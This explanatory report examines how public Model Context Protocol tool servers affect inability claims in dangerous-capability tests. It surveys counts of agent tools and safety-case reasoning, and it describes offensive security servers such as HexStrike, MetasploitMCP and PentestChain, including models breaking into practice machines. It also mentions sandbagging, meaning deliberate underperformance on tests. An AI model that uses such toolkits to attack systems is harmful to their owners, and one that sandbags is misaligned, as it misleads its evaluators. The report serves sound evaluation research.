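# Model Context Protocol servers as ready-made specialist tools for AI agents, and what they mean for dangerous-capability tests

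## What a tool server is, and what an inability claim needs from a test

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic published it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted it in 2025. A program that offers tools through the standard is called an MCP server, or tool server. Many tool servers do ordinary office and programming work, such as reading files or searching a company's records. Others operate software that specialists use to probe computer networks, reverse-engineer programs or look up proteins, and much of this is free to download.

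These servers matter when developers argue that their models are safe. A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can do, or substantially help with, something that could cause severe harm. If the model fails even after testers have tried to bring out its best performance, the developer can argue that it is safe in that respect because it cannot do the harmful thing. This argument is called an inability claim. But a model's performance depends partly on its tools, so the failure is weaker evidence if people outside the company can give the same model better tools than the testers did. How much weaker depends on what the tools add and who can get them.

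### How a model uses a tool

A language model produces text and cannot open a file or query a database on its own, so developers surround it with ordinary software that runs a loop. The software gives the model the task and a description of the available tools. When a tool would help, the model writes a request in a fixed format, with the tool's name and a value for each of its inputs. The software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input as text. The model then writes another request or a final answer. An AI agent is a model that works in such a loop and chooses its own next steps toward a goal.

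In a test, the harness is everything around the model: the prompts, the loop, the tools, the computing environment and the budget. The same model can score quite differently in different harnesses.

MCP standardises the connection between the loop and the tools. It involves three kinds of software. The host is the application a person runs, such as a chat program or a coding assistant, and it handles the exchange with the model. Inside the host, each client manages the connection to one server, so a host that uses five servers runs five clients. The server offers the tools and may run on the same machine or a remote one.

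Under the March 2025 edition of the specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a client had to begin by opening a session in which it and the server each declared the features they supported. Both then had to keep to those declarations until the session ended. The July 2026 edition (Model Context Protocol, 2026) makes this opening exchange optional. A client may send a discovery request to learn what a server supports, or it may skip that step and send other requests immediately. Each request now carries the version and capability information that the session used to hold.

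The client then requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the format of its inputs. The host passes this list to the model. Servers can change their lists while they run, so an agent may find a tool that was missing earlier. In an example from the Model Context Protocol documentation, a server for a database can offer tools that run queries, a copy of the schema (the plan of what the database stores and where) and sample prompts that show how to use the tools.

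Suppose a public library builds a server like that for its catalogue. Its list contains one tool, "search_catalogue", with the description "Find books by subject and date" and two inputs, a subject and a year. A reader asks for recent books on beekeeping. The model writes a request that names "search_catalogue" and fills in "beekeeping" and 2020. The host passes the request to the client, which sends it to the server. The server searches the catalogue and returns four titles with their shelf marks, as text. The host adds that text to the model's input, and the model answers the reader. The model did not need to know the catalogue's query language or where the database was.

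### Why a shared standard changes the numbers

Tool use is older than MCP. OpenAI introduced a version called function calling in 2023, and ChatGPT had plug-ins. But those connectors each worked with only one vendor's products, so a tool's author had to write a new one for each vendor.

Connecting M applications to N tools takes M × N custom connectors. With a shared standard, each application needs one client and each tool needs one server, for a total of M + N. For 10 applications and 200 tools, that is 210 pieces of software instead of 2,000. The saving depends on scale, since two applications and two tools need four pieces either way. Adding an eleventh application to the larger system would take one client instead of 200 connectors, which is an even larger proportional saving.

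That last figure matters most for safety testing. A tool server works with every model that runs in an MCP host, including models that no one has trained yet. A model that its developer tested in the spring can also use a server that someone else publishes in the summer, without changes to either. There are already well over 100,000 public agent tools.

No single model developer can cut off the supply of tool servers, because the protocol is an open standard and anyone can write and publish a server. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created the protocol at Anthropic, but in December 2025 the company donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block.

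### Thin wrappers, thick wrappers and shell access

Tool servers differ widely in how much expertise they add. A thin wrapper, such as the library's search tool, adds none and only passes a request to an existing program and returns the output. A thick wrapper carries out several expert steps when the model names a goal. If the library offered a tool that builds a reading list for a beginner, the server might search the catalogue, drop outdated editions, rank the rest by difficulty and check which copies are on the shelf. The server's code would then contain some of a librarian's judgement, and a model that makes poor reading lists unaided could deliver a good one.

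For testing, the relevant comparison is between a tool server and shell access, which is the ability to type commands into a computer's operating system and run any program installed there. An agent with shell access and the right program can already do nearly everything that a thin wrapper around that program permits. The wrapper saves the agent from having to write correct commands and interpret raw output, which mainly helps models that often get commands wrong. For a capable model, testers who grant shell access and install the relevant programs have therefore covered most thin wrappers without using MCP. The exception is a server that connects to something outside the machine, such as a remote service or a subscription database.

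Shell access is a much poorer substitute for a thick wrapper. It gives the model the programs but not the expert's knowledge of which to run, in what order, and what to do with the results. The model has to supply that knowledge itself, and the test is often meant to determine whether it can. Many real servers fall between the two types.

### The inability claim as a chain

The form of inability claim that developers and evaluators now use dates from work on safety cases in 2024. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting, and six British industries already used them. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) considered how to make one for advanced AI and sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control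 argument is that it could not do so given the measures around it, such as monitoring. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would not cause a catastrophe even if it could, and a deference argument relies on assurances from credible AI advisers.

Inability is the simplest of these to state. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches it as the claim that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tries to. Clymer and colleagues define the claim broadly. It must hold for a model on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power, as if the developer had released it to the world and removed every restriction.

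Later that year, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute applied the idea to cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024). Their template shows each step of the argument clearly.

It begins with a harm and a threat actor, the kind of person or group that might misuse the model to cause that harm. In the main example, the harm is an attack on critical national infrastructure through weaknesses in its software, and the threat actor is a "technical non-expert". The developer must show that the model does not raise this person to the next tier, a "cybersecurity apprentice". Goemans and colleagues advise developers to examine the easiest harmful scenarios first, since a model that cannot enable those is unlikely to enable harder ones.

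Nobody can run the test on a real power grid, so evaluators choose proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. They are easy to grade because the solver either finds the string or does not. Evaluators can usually give the same form to longer exercises on a cyber range, a simulated network for trying attacks safely. The tasks support the inability claim only if a model that fails them would also fail at a real attack.

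Then the evaluators place the model in a harness. In some tests people work with the model through a chat window, and in others the model works on its own as an agent. Finally, the evaluators compare the score with a threshold, which should come from measuring how non-experts and apprentices perform on the same tasks with only internet search. If the score stays below the threshold and every earlier step is sound, the model does not supply the uplift.

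Several of these links can break for reasons unrelated to tools. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could tempt evaluators to pick tasks the model does badly on, and that volunteers in a study may not try as hard as real attackers. Tools are part of the harness, and the template covers them under elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance. Its most demanding standard includes tools such as a web browser, software that lets the model act as an agent, and fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task. Evaluators should continue until further effort brings little improvement. The template separates ordinary shortfalls in elicitation from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Leaving out a useful tool that attackers have is an ordinary shortfall.

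Under the template, a scenario about unsophisticated attackers may need only limited elicitation, while one about sophisticated attackers needs more. This was sensible in 2024, because the quality of a harness roughly followed the skill of whoever built it. When Goemans and colleagues consider an attacker who builds an agent around the model, for example, they describe someone "with technical skills". Ready-made tool servers weaken that link, because a novice can install a toolkit that an expert built. The right harness for testing the novice scenario therefore depends on what a novice can obtain, which may be far more than a novice could make. Whether novices get good results from such toolkits is an empirical question that the template cannot resolve.

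Tools can also distort the threshold. If testers give the model a thick wrapper but give the human volunteers only internet search, the wrapper accounts for part of the difference in scores. For a fair comparison, both the model and the volunteers need the wrapper.

### One failed test and many possible harnesses

A single success shows that a model has a dangerous capability, but showing that it lacks the capability is harder, as Clymer and colleagues point out, because a model may not reveal everything it can do. If *s*(*h*) is the model's score in harness *h* and *T* is the threshold, the inability claim is that *s*(*h*) is below *T* for every harness the threat actor could realistically put together. The test measures only *s*(*h*₀), the score in the one harness that the evaluators built.

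To infer the claim from the measurement, the developer needs a reason to believe that no available harness would raise the score by *T* − *s*(*h*₀) or more. For example, if the threshold were 50% and the model scored 20%, the claim would survive any improvement of less than 30 points. Every new public tool server gives an attacker more harnesses to choose from without removing any, so the best score available to the attacker can rise but cannot fall. Some tools confuse a model and lower its score, but an attacker who notices can leave them out.

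Clymer and colleagues saw this problem before MCP existed. They wrote about scaffolding, meaning other software that users combine with a model, and expected that a developer's testers would probably not find the best scaffolding for any given task. They offered two ways to cope. The first is to establish a margin of safety by showing, for example with easier versions of the tasks, that the model is so far from the dangerous capability that better scaffolding is unlikely to close the gap. Their example of a system unlikely to cause a catastrophe is GPT-2, a model from 2019, and it is hard to think of a tool server that would change that. The second is to watch for progress in scaffolding and reassess the model when something better appears. This works only if the developer has kept the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) secure and can withdraw the model. Once a developer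 has published the weights, anyone can keep a copy, so the developer has to rely on the margin of safety.

Goemans and colleagues similarly suggest that evaluators follow public leaderboards and code-sharing sites to see what people are adding to models, and set cautious thresholds because some builders will keep their improvements to themselves. Public tool servers are easier to account for because evaluators can find, install and try them, which they cannot do with an attacker's private toolkit.

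Fine-tuning does not make all this unnecessary. In the argument that Clymer and colleagues describe, the model must fail the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them, typically with human demonstrations. Training on good demonstrations may teach the model some of the procedure an expert would build into a thick wrapper, but it does not connect the model to a database or a remote service. Clymer and colleagues also say that researchers poorly understand when fine-tuning brings out everything a model can do.

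### Where the claim still carries weight

Clymer and colleagues did not expect inability arguments to last. They rated dangerous-capability tests as potentially strong evidence but weak at scaling to more powerful systems, since an AI able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities. Developers would then have to rely on control arguments, and later on trustworthiness arguments.

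By late 2026 that handover was still incomplete. The clearest evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents. In October, its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer did not intend). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and only secondarily because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had a right of veto but made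 no redactions.

The misalignment argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation the report lists is that those capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

This is an inability claim with an unusual threat actor, the model itself, and much of the concern is about models working inside Anthropic. There the company decides which tools an agent starts with and can test the agent with the same ones, although an agent with shell access and an internet connection might still fetch more. But a developer doesn't know which tools outsiders will attach to its model. METR's agreement in October is therefore weak evidence that an inability claim would hold against outsiders who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon.

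Even in the laboratory, claims that a model lacks a capability now rely less on test scores. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement on the tests, past trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. An earlier Anthropic claim, about Claude Opus 4.6, relied even less on measurement. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the model had saturated most of the relevant tests, and the claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's research suggests that such surveys give poorly calibrated answers.

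A missing tool casts doubt only on low scores, so it isn't a concern when a model solves the hardest available tasks in a plain harness. Tools matter most for models that narrowly fail, and it is getting harder to judge how close a model is to passing. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities that could speed up AI research were also becoming harder to measure. The same month, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

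## A count of 177,436 public agent tools

How much public tools could help a model that narrowly fails a dangerous-capability test depends first on which tools exist. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) catalogues 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. Merlin Stein works at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The catalogue was part of a collaboration with the Bank of England, partly to spot early signs of AI agents making payments. Its categories are poorly suited to checking dangerous-capability tests because it wasn't designed for that purpose.

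### Collecting and classifying the tools

Stein searched GitHub, the largest site for sharing source code, for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star, which is roughly a user's bookmark. Adding projects from Smithery, a commercial directory of tool servers, brought the total to 73,338 candidates. Stein then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to read the projects' documentation, discard those that were not servers and list the tools that the others described. After Stein also removed duplicates and servers without a clear list of tools, 19,388 servers remained, with about nine tools each. Because the count relies on documentation, it can include tools that a developer described but never got working.

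The same language model then sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, such as a file or a bank balance. The model also classified each server as giving access to either one service or an open environment such as the web. Finally, it matched each tool to one of the 18,796 tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The model could not process that many tasks at once, so it chose one of 12 broad fields, then a narrower group within the field, and then a task.

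To check the results, 14 people with graduate degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 items without seeing the model's answers. Their labels matched the model's 81% of the time for perception, reasoning or action, and 78% of the time for the broad fields. Labels for the narrower groups were less reliable, so Stein reports mainly the broad fields.

### What developers publish and what they download

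The number of public agent tools grew about 36-fold, from roughly 4,888 in January 2025 to 177,436 in February 2026. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools. Business, finance and customer service came next with 18%.

Stein used downloads as a proxy for tool use because nobody can observe every tool call an agent makes. Stein could match 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total, to download figures from npm and PyPI, the registries from which programmers install JavaScript and Python software. Monthly downloads of these servers rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Servers for software and IT accounted for 90% of the downloads. Over the full 16 months, action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65%, largely because of tools that control a web browser or a whole computer.

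The 65% needs careful reading because Stein counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has one tool that reads web pages and three that click, type and submit forms, each installation adds one perception use and three action uses, even if the agent only ever reads. Also, 13 servers received 79% of npm downloads, so misclassifying one of them, or a change in its popularity, could noticeably shift the overall share.

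Download figures also miss a lot of use, including servers that run remotely, copies that companies keep internally and the ready-made connectors in chat applications. They can overstate use too, since a developer who sets up a new virtual machine may download the same server again. Stein cautions that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out. The move towards action tools is probably real, since it also appears among servers from registered companies, but the 65% figure does not measure what agents do in practice.

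Leaving the most popular tools out of a dangerous-capability test probably matters least. Many of them control a browser or run code, and a harness with shell access and a browser already lets the model do both. Testers are more likely to have missed a specialist server with few users. Popularity matters for tracking how common some kind of misuse is becoming, but a claim that a model is unable to do something dangerous can be wrong because of a server that almost nobody uses, since an attacker needs to download it only once.

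### Security and the life sciences

Stein does not report how many tools serve security work or the life sciences. A second, automatic grouping of the servers produced clusters labelled "Security" and "ChemBio", but the study does not give their sizes. The grouping ignored any cluster smaller than 0.3% of the data, which suggests that each contained at least several dozen servers. The broad fields are little help in estimating the number of security tools, because most probably fall under IT but a server for the reverse-engineering program Ghidra appears as an example of scientific research.

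Stein matched 880 servers with 5,923 tools, about 3% of the total, to occupations in the life, physical and social sciences. This is the nearest figure for the life sciences, but it also covers fields such as physics and economics. A separate count for the life sciences was possible, since Stein made one for payments. Servers that could carry out a payment rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

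*Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) sorts tools by what they do and treats security, research and healthcare as separate fields. Of 21,070 functions that at least two projects offered, 1,612 (8%) were for security, 537 for research and 368 for healthcare. The figures do not distinguish tools for attackers from tools for defenders, and many security tools serve both.

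*A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) grouped 28,325 projects by topic and found 423 biomedical ones. None of the topics was security, but three quarters of the projects were either in one general topic or in none, and these may include security servers.

Tang and colleagues put only 15% of tools under software development, compared with Stein's 67% for software and IT. Stein's category covers all IT work, while Tang and colleagues have separate categories for infrastructure, data, security and several other technical fields. The lower share therefore does not mean that developers have turned away from software tools.

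### Servers written with AI help

AI systems now help write many MCP servers. Stein counted a server as AI-assisted if its project history showed at least one sign of a coding agent within 30 days of the project's creation, such as a line crediting the agent as co-author, a settings file for it, or a mention of it by name. By this measure, the share of new servers made with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the main agent used in 69% of the AI-assisted servers.

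The search of project histories can both undercount and overcount AI-assisted servers. It misses code that a developer copies from a chat window, which leaves no trace. When Stein ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on the documentation of 197 projects, it flagged 85, of which the search had caught only 24. The search might also count a server whose developer mentions Claude Code only because the server works with it. Part of the rise may come from developers who switched from chatbots, which leave no record in the project, to coding agents that sign their work. These problems would not easily explain a rise from 6% to 62%, but the 62% includes servers built with any amount of AI help, and some may be mostly human work.

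In *Hunt Them All*, a separate study for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser found AI accounts among the contributors to 8.3% of about 19,000 server projects. From features of the code, such as emoji and unusually heavy error handling, they estimated that AI had helped with at least 20%. This second estimate is rough, because human programmers use emoji too. Stein's comparable figure, which covers all servers, old and new, is 28%.

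In *How are AI Agents used?*, its public summary of Stein's study, the UK AI Security Institute took the trend as a sign that the supply of human developers no longer limits how fast tools appear. That is plausible for thin wrappers, because turning an existing interface into a server is fairly mechanical. The data do not show whether AI systems can also write good thick wrappers.

### Counts since February 2026

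The supply has kept growing, though it is hard to say exactly how fast. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official MCP registry as it grew from 3,510 active servers on 30 April to 18,966 on 28 July. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 on 22 August. Some of the added servers were presumably older ones that their owners had only just registered, so the creation dates of GitHub projects are better evidence of new work. After Chidambaram and colleagues removed empty, inactive and toy projects, about half of those left were created in the first half of 2026.

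The totals depend heavily on what the researchers included:

| Source | Date (2026) | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein | February | Servers with at least one star and documented tools | 19,388 |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | June | GitHub projects related to MCP, including some that are not servers | 148,919 |
| Chidambaram and colleagues | June | The same, without empty, inactive and toy projects | 33,319 |
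| Afsar | August | Servers in the official registry | 24,135 |
| Tang and colleagues | October | Listings across 17 marketplaces | 368,754 |
| Tang and colleagues | October | Separate projects behind those listings | 124,267 |

Tang and colleagues extracted 1,328,233 tools, more than seven times Stein's total. Much of the difference is because they covered more directories and read source code instead of documentation.

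Many of the tools duplicate one another's functions. The 953,172 tools that Tang and colleagues could classify performed 58,915 distinct functions, and 18 of the tools did nothing but send email through Gmail. Some of this repetition comes from copying. *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems* (Kim, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the code of 8,861 tool projects by different developers and checked samples by hand. Among the most similar pairs of MCP projects, 60% were copies by one measure of similarity and 85% by another. The paper calls copying pervasive, but fewer than a tenth of the projects had a suspiciously close match. Removing a single server for safety reasons would rarely make its functions unavailable, because about three quarters of tools had at least 20 alternatives.

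Most tools also seem to be thin wrappers. Chidambaram and colleagues cite an earlier study of 116 official servers, in which 92% of the tools only passed requests to an existing interface. Official servers may not be typical. If that proportion does hold more widely, only a small minority of public tools could supply expertise that a model lacks, though that would still be a lot of tools.

Many of the servers do not work. Afsar drew 400 installable servers at random from the official registry and tried to start each one once, without supplying passwords or making repairs. Only 195 completed the opening exchange with a client, while 150 failed to start properly and 53 needed credentials. Some of the failures may have been temporary, and a capable coding agent could probably repair others, so a determined attacker may still be able to use a server that failed this test.

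Remote servers can disappear without warning. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) reports successful connections to 76 of 179 listed addresses. Between July and August, servers that run only remotely overtook those that users can only install themselves. This shift makes downloads a less reliable measure of use, and it complicates testing because evaluators cannot copy a remote server into an offline test environment.

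Finding the few servers that matter for a particular test also takes a lot of work. The census in *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) covered 72,606 published versions of 21,643 servers in the official registry, and none of the records listed the server's tools. An evaluator has to find them in the documentation or the code, or connect to the server and request a list.

### A calendar server and the date of a test

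On 5 December 2024, ten days after Anthropic released MCP, a GitHub user published an unofficial server for Google Calendar. Stein points out that Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to its chat application only in April 2025, and OpenAI followed in August. An evaluator who tested a model in January 2025 with only its official product features would have left out a tool the public already had. Searching the public directories before the test would have prevented this omission.

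A developer that searches for servers before releasing a model cannot find those that do not exist yet. A model released in January 2025 and still in service 13 months later would have gained access to more than 170,000 public tools, so its developer would have had to keep checking new ones, as Clymer and colleagues advised for scaffolding.

The calendar is only one example, and Stein did not measure a typical delay. The server was also a thin wrapper. Stein notes that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, a browser with the user's login, or code with an access key, and the same presumably holds for a calendar. A test that gave the model a browser and a login would have covered most of what the new server offered. The delay matters more for thick wrappers and for servers that connect to outside services.

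## Servers for security toolkits and reverse engineering

Two kinds of tool server are directly relevant to whether a model can attack computer systems. One runs penetration-testing programs, which security staff use to attack their own organisation's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. The other runs reverse-engineering suites, which turn compiled programs back into readable form. Most of this software is older than MCP and much of it is free, so an agent with shell access could already run it. What the servers add to shell access ranges from almost nothing to a complete attack procedure.

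### Kali Linux and its thinnest server

The security company OffSec founded Kali Linux, a free version of Linux for penetration testers. Three consecutive Kali releases each added a tool server. The release notes list mcp-kali-server in September 2025, HexStrike AI in December 2025, and MetasploitMCP in the first release of 2026, which Kali's news feed dates to 24 March. All three servers are in Kali's online package collection, so a test machine that runs Kali does not necessarily have them installed.

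The developer Wh0am123 publishes mcp-kali-server on GitHub, and the Kali team packages it. Kali Linux's *mcp-kali-server* page gives its installed size as 56 KB. The server sends the model's command to a Kali terminal and returns the output. According to Glama's *MCP Kali Server*, a copy of the project's documentation, the server has named tools for ten well-known security programs and also accepts any other command.

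An MCP server that lets a model operate a whole Kali machine is shell access in another form, so it adds nothing to a test in which the model already has a shell. It makes more difference to someone using an ordinary chat application, because it gives the application control of the machine.

Kali Linux's guide *Kali & LLM* (2026) demonstrates the server by connecting a Kali machine to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application. The user asked in plain English for a scan of a public practice machine. The application asked for permission, the server ran one standard scanning program, and the results came back 14 seconds later for the model to summarise. Anthropic's free plan was enough, but making the separate systems communicate took some knowledge of Linux. The server does not include the programs it operates, and when it first started it reported that four security programs were missing.

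Other developers have built fuller versions. *Kali MCP Server*, by puffert, has 72 tools and is meant to replace Kali's own server, which puffert criticises for returning raw text that the model has to interpret. The replacement converts the output of common programs into labelled fields and keeps a running record of the machines, passwords and weaknesses that the tools find. It also gives the model instructions, such as to follow the usual order of a penetration test, avoid repeating scans, and stop and ask after three failed attempts.

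These features could help a model that loses track of long tasks. But puffert is criticising a competitor, and the project's published evidence is 54 automated tests of its code, which do not compare how models perform with the two servers. Testers can get some of this benefit without the server by putting similar instructions in the prompt and letting the model keep notes in a file.

### A thin wrapper around packaged expertise

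Metasploit is a long-established framework with a large library of exploits, which are programs that take advantage of known weaknesses. It also manages the access that a successful exploit gains. The Playbooks directory entry *Metasploit Framework MCP server* (2025) credits the MetasploitMCP server to a developer or group called GH05TCREW and dates its release to 14 April 2025, eleven months before Kali added it. The server's tools run exploits and manage the resulting connections. The project's own documentation, *Metasploit MCP Server*, also lists tools that search the library.

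The package takes up only 104 KB, according to Kali Linux's *metasploitmcp* page, which records an update in May 2026. It is small because it is a thin wrapper around Metasploit, which contains the exploits and which the user has to install and run separately. For each exploit, someone with expertise has already worked out how to use a weakness to gain access. People could use these exploits directly long before models could request them through MCP.

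Like other thin wrappers, a Metasploit server gives the model no more expertise than a shell on a machine with Metasploit installed, so the list of programs on a test machine is more informative than whether the harness uses MCP. The protocol itself seems to add little. In *Evaluation Report on MCP Servers*, Luo, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several widely used general-purpose servers and found no noticeable improvement over ordinary function calls.

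### HexStrike AI's tools and built-in agents

HexStrike AI has a more ambitious design. Ecosyste.ms' *hexstrike-ai* (2025), a catalogue record that reproduces the project's documentation, shows that the developer m0x4m4 created the project on GitHub on 10 July 2025. By January 2026 it had 6,161 stars, and other users had copied it 1,390 times. Kali Linux's *hexstrike-ai* page lists its installed size as 2.75 MB, about 26 times that of the Metasploit server.

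m0x4m4 advertises more than 150 security tools, for jobs such as scanning networks, testing websites, checking cloud accounts, cracking passwords and examining compiled programs. The list is generous. It includes the ordinary programs with which customers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google manage their cloud accounts, and a website where people check whether their details have leaked. Several programs appear in more than one category.

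Users must also install most of these programs themselves, because HexStrike doesn't do it for them. When Cylab, a Belgian cyber-defence laboratory, tried the server for *Experimenting with AI driven pentesting*, the tester found 73 tools available on a Kali machine, about half the advertised number. The desktop application the tester chose for the model then failed to start because Kali no longer supplied a component it needed. These are small problems for someone who knows Linux or for a capable coding agent, but they could stop a novice who doesn't have such an agent.

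If HexStrike adds expertise, it does so through twelve components that m0x4m4 calls autonomous AI agents. Some choose which programs to run and with what settings, look up known weaknesses in the target's software, or look for ways to combine several weaknesses into a longer attack. At least four do housekeeping, such as monitoring performance and recovering from errors. If the others work as advertised, HexStrike is a thick wrapper that supplies much of the plan for an attack.

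The word "agents" may be misleading, though. Kali's list of HexStrike's software dependencies includes no machine-learning library and no AI company's software development kit. This suggests that the "agents" are mostly fixed rules in ordinary code, although they could still contact a model over the internet. Fixed rules can help a model that would choose badly by itself, but a model with better judgement might gain nothing from them, or do worse by following them.

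According to its documentation, HexStrike finds 98.7% of vulnerabilities, against 85% for manual testing, solves 89% of capture-the-flag challenges, against an average of 65% for human experts, and writes reports 144 times faster than people do. m0x4m4 does not state which model produced these figures, on which tasks, or who the human experts were. The documentation also lists 99.9% availability, which makes little sense for software that people run on their own machines.

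Even if the figures were right, manual work would be the wrong baseline for HexStrike. Professional testers already use the scanners that HexStrike operates, so part of any gain comes from software they have had for years. An inability claim depends on comparing the same model on the same tasks, with HexStrike and then with only a shell and the same programs. m0x4m4 has announced version 7.0, with more than 250 tools and agents, but Kali was still distributing version 6.0 in June 2026.

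### Two academic toolkits with measured results

Researchers have published results for two smaller toolkits. *PentestMCP* (Ezetta and Feng, October 2025) describes the thinner one, a library from Portland State University. Its four servers offer ten tools, many of them thin wrappers. Seven of the tools operate Metasploit, and the other three operate a network scanner, a vulnerability scanner and a program that sends web requests.

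Ezetta and Feng gave four models access to the servers and asked them to break into two practice machines, each with a different weakness from 2017. One weakness had led to the data breach at the credit agency Equifax, and the WannaCry ransomware had spread through the other. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash broke into both machines, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and xAI's Grok 4 broke into neither.

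GPT-4o identified the weakness on the Equifax-style machine but then chose attack code for the wrong type of processor. A thin wrapper leaves that choice to the model. A thick one could have removed the unsuitable options, which might well have turned the failure into a success.

Grok 4 made only three tool calls on each machine. It may have been unable to continue, or it may have stopped early and needed only a different prompt. A developer would have to find out which before using such a result to claim that a model lacks a capability.

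o3 hardly needed the toolkit on the Equifax-style machine. It wrote its own exploit, sent it with the web-request tool and never used the Metasploit server. It needed four tool calls, compared with Gemini's seven. Wrappers that help a weaker model may therefore be irrelevant to a stronger one, at least on a weakness as well known as this.

The results show that some models from the first half of 2025 could already carry out a complete attack on an old, known weakness through thin wrappers. Both weaknesses tested were famous and had published exploits, so the models' training data probably covered them. The experiment does not show how much the servers help, because Ezetta and Feng did not run the models without them. They also report only one result for each model on each machine and describe the comparison as initial.

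*PentestChain* (Patel and Almaiah, 2026) describes a design at the other extreme, in which the model does very little. Any MCP host can operate its ten-phase attack framework through eleven tools. The framework's core is a table of 41 entries that match software on the target with exploits in Metasploit. When an entry matches, the framework prepares the exploit without calling a model. The model handles nine limited jobs, such as labelling and ranking, and suggests an exploit when the table has no match. If no model is available, fixed rules do these jobs instead.

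Patel and Almaiah ran the framework with a 7-billion-parameter model, small enough for a good home computer, and free online models as backup. On older target systems, it prepared an average of 11.5 exploits per run and gained confirmed access. This took about 22 minutes and required no fees for AI services. The table covers only software that its makers have added to it, so the results may not carry over to well-maintained targets or unknown weaknesses.

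PentestChain shows why a success with a thick wrapper can be hard to interpret. If a small model breaks into a machine with its help, the success is mostly due to the table, which an attacker could have used without any model, so it is weak evidence that the model is dangerous. Evaluators can separate the two contributions by running the framework once with its fixed rules alone and once with the model, and counting only the difference as uplift from the model.

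Thin wrappers can also help small models. Patel and Almaiah cite a review by Happe and Cito, which found that small and mid-sized models often describe an attack correctly but fail to carry it out. Tools with clearly defined inputs recovered much of the lost performance. If this holds generally, testers who give a small model only a shell could considerably underestimate its abilities, though a frontier model's results would barely change under the same setup.

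Ezetta and Feng's library shares the name PentestMCP with a second project, so their results are easy to confuse. According to Patel and Almaiah, the second project combined several agents with GPT-4.1 and succeeded in 56.6% of its exploitation attempts across more than 100 known vulnerabilities. That figure does not describe the library, because the second project is a full framework with its own planning.

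### How reverse-engineering servers help a model read programs

When a compiler translates source code into machine instructions, it usually discards the programmers' comments and most of the meaningful names they chose. Reverse-engineering suites work backwards from the instructions. They find the program's functions (its separate blocks of code) and produce an approximate version in a readable programming language, with placeholder names. Defenders use these suites to study malware, and both defenders and attackers use them to look for weaknesses in software whose source code is secret.

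Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency developed and gives away, is one of the best-known reverse-engineering suites. In March 2025 a developer called LaurieWired published *GhidraMCP*, a server that lets a model use Ghidra to get the readable version of a function, list the parts of a program and rename them. The server originally worked through Ghidra's graphical interface, which is awkward for automated testing because evaluators often run many copies of a test on machines without a screen. It can now also open and analyse a program without that interface.

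Another server took that approach from the start. According to PyPI's *PyGhidra-MCP* page, it can analyse all the programs in a project at once and answer questions about several functions in one request. It can also start a graphical interface when a person wants to watch. A third project, also called GhidraMCP, offers 70 tools, all listed on GitHub's *GhidraMCP* page.

The makers of angr, another analysis suite, built a server into its graphical interface. A person can watch the readable code change on screen while the agent works. The interface also records the time, inputs and outcome of every tool call, according to angr's *MCP Server* documentation. Evaluators could use this record to check whether a model that failed had used its tools properly.

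These servers can give an agent three things that a bare shell does not provide by itself. One is a lasting database of the program. A suite may need a long time to analyse a large program, and an agent that repeated the analysis for every question would waste most of its budget. The server keeps the analysis open between calls, and angr's server can also save it to a file, with all names and comments, for use in a later session.

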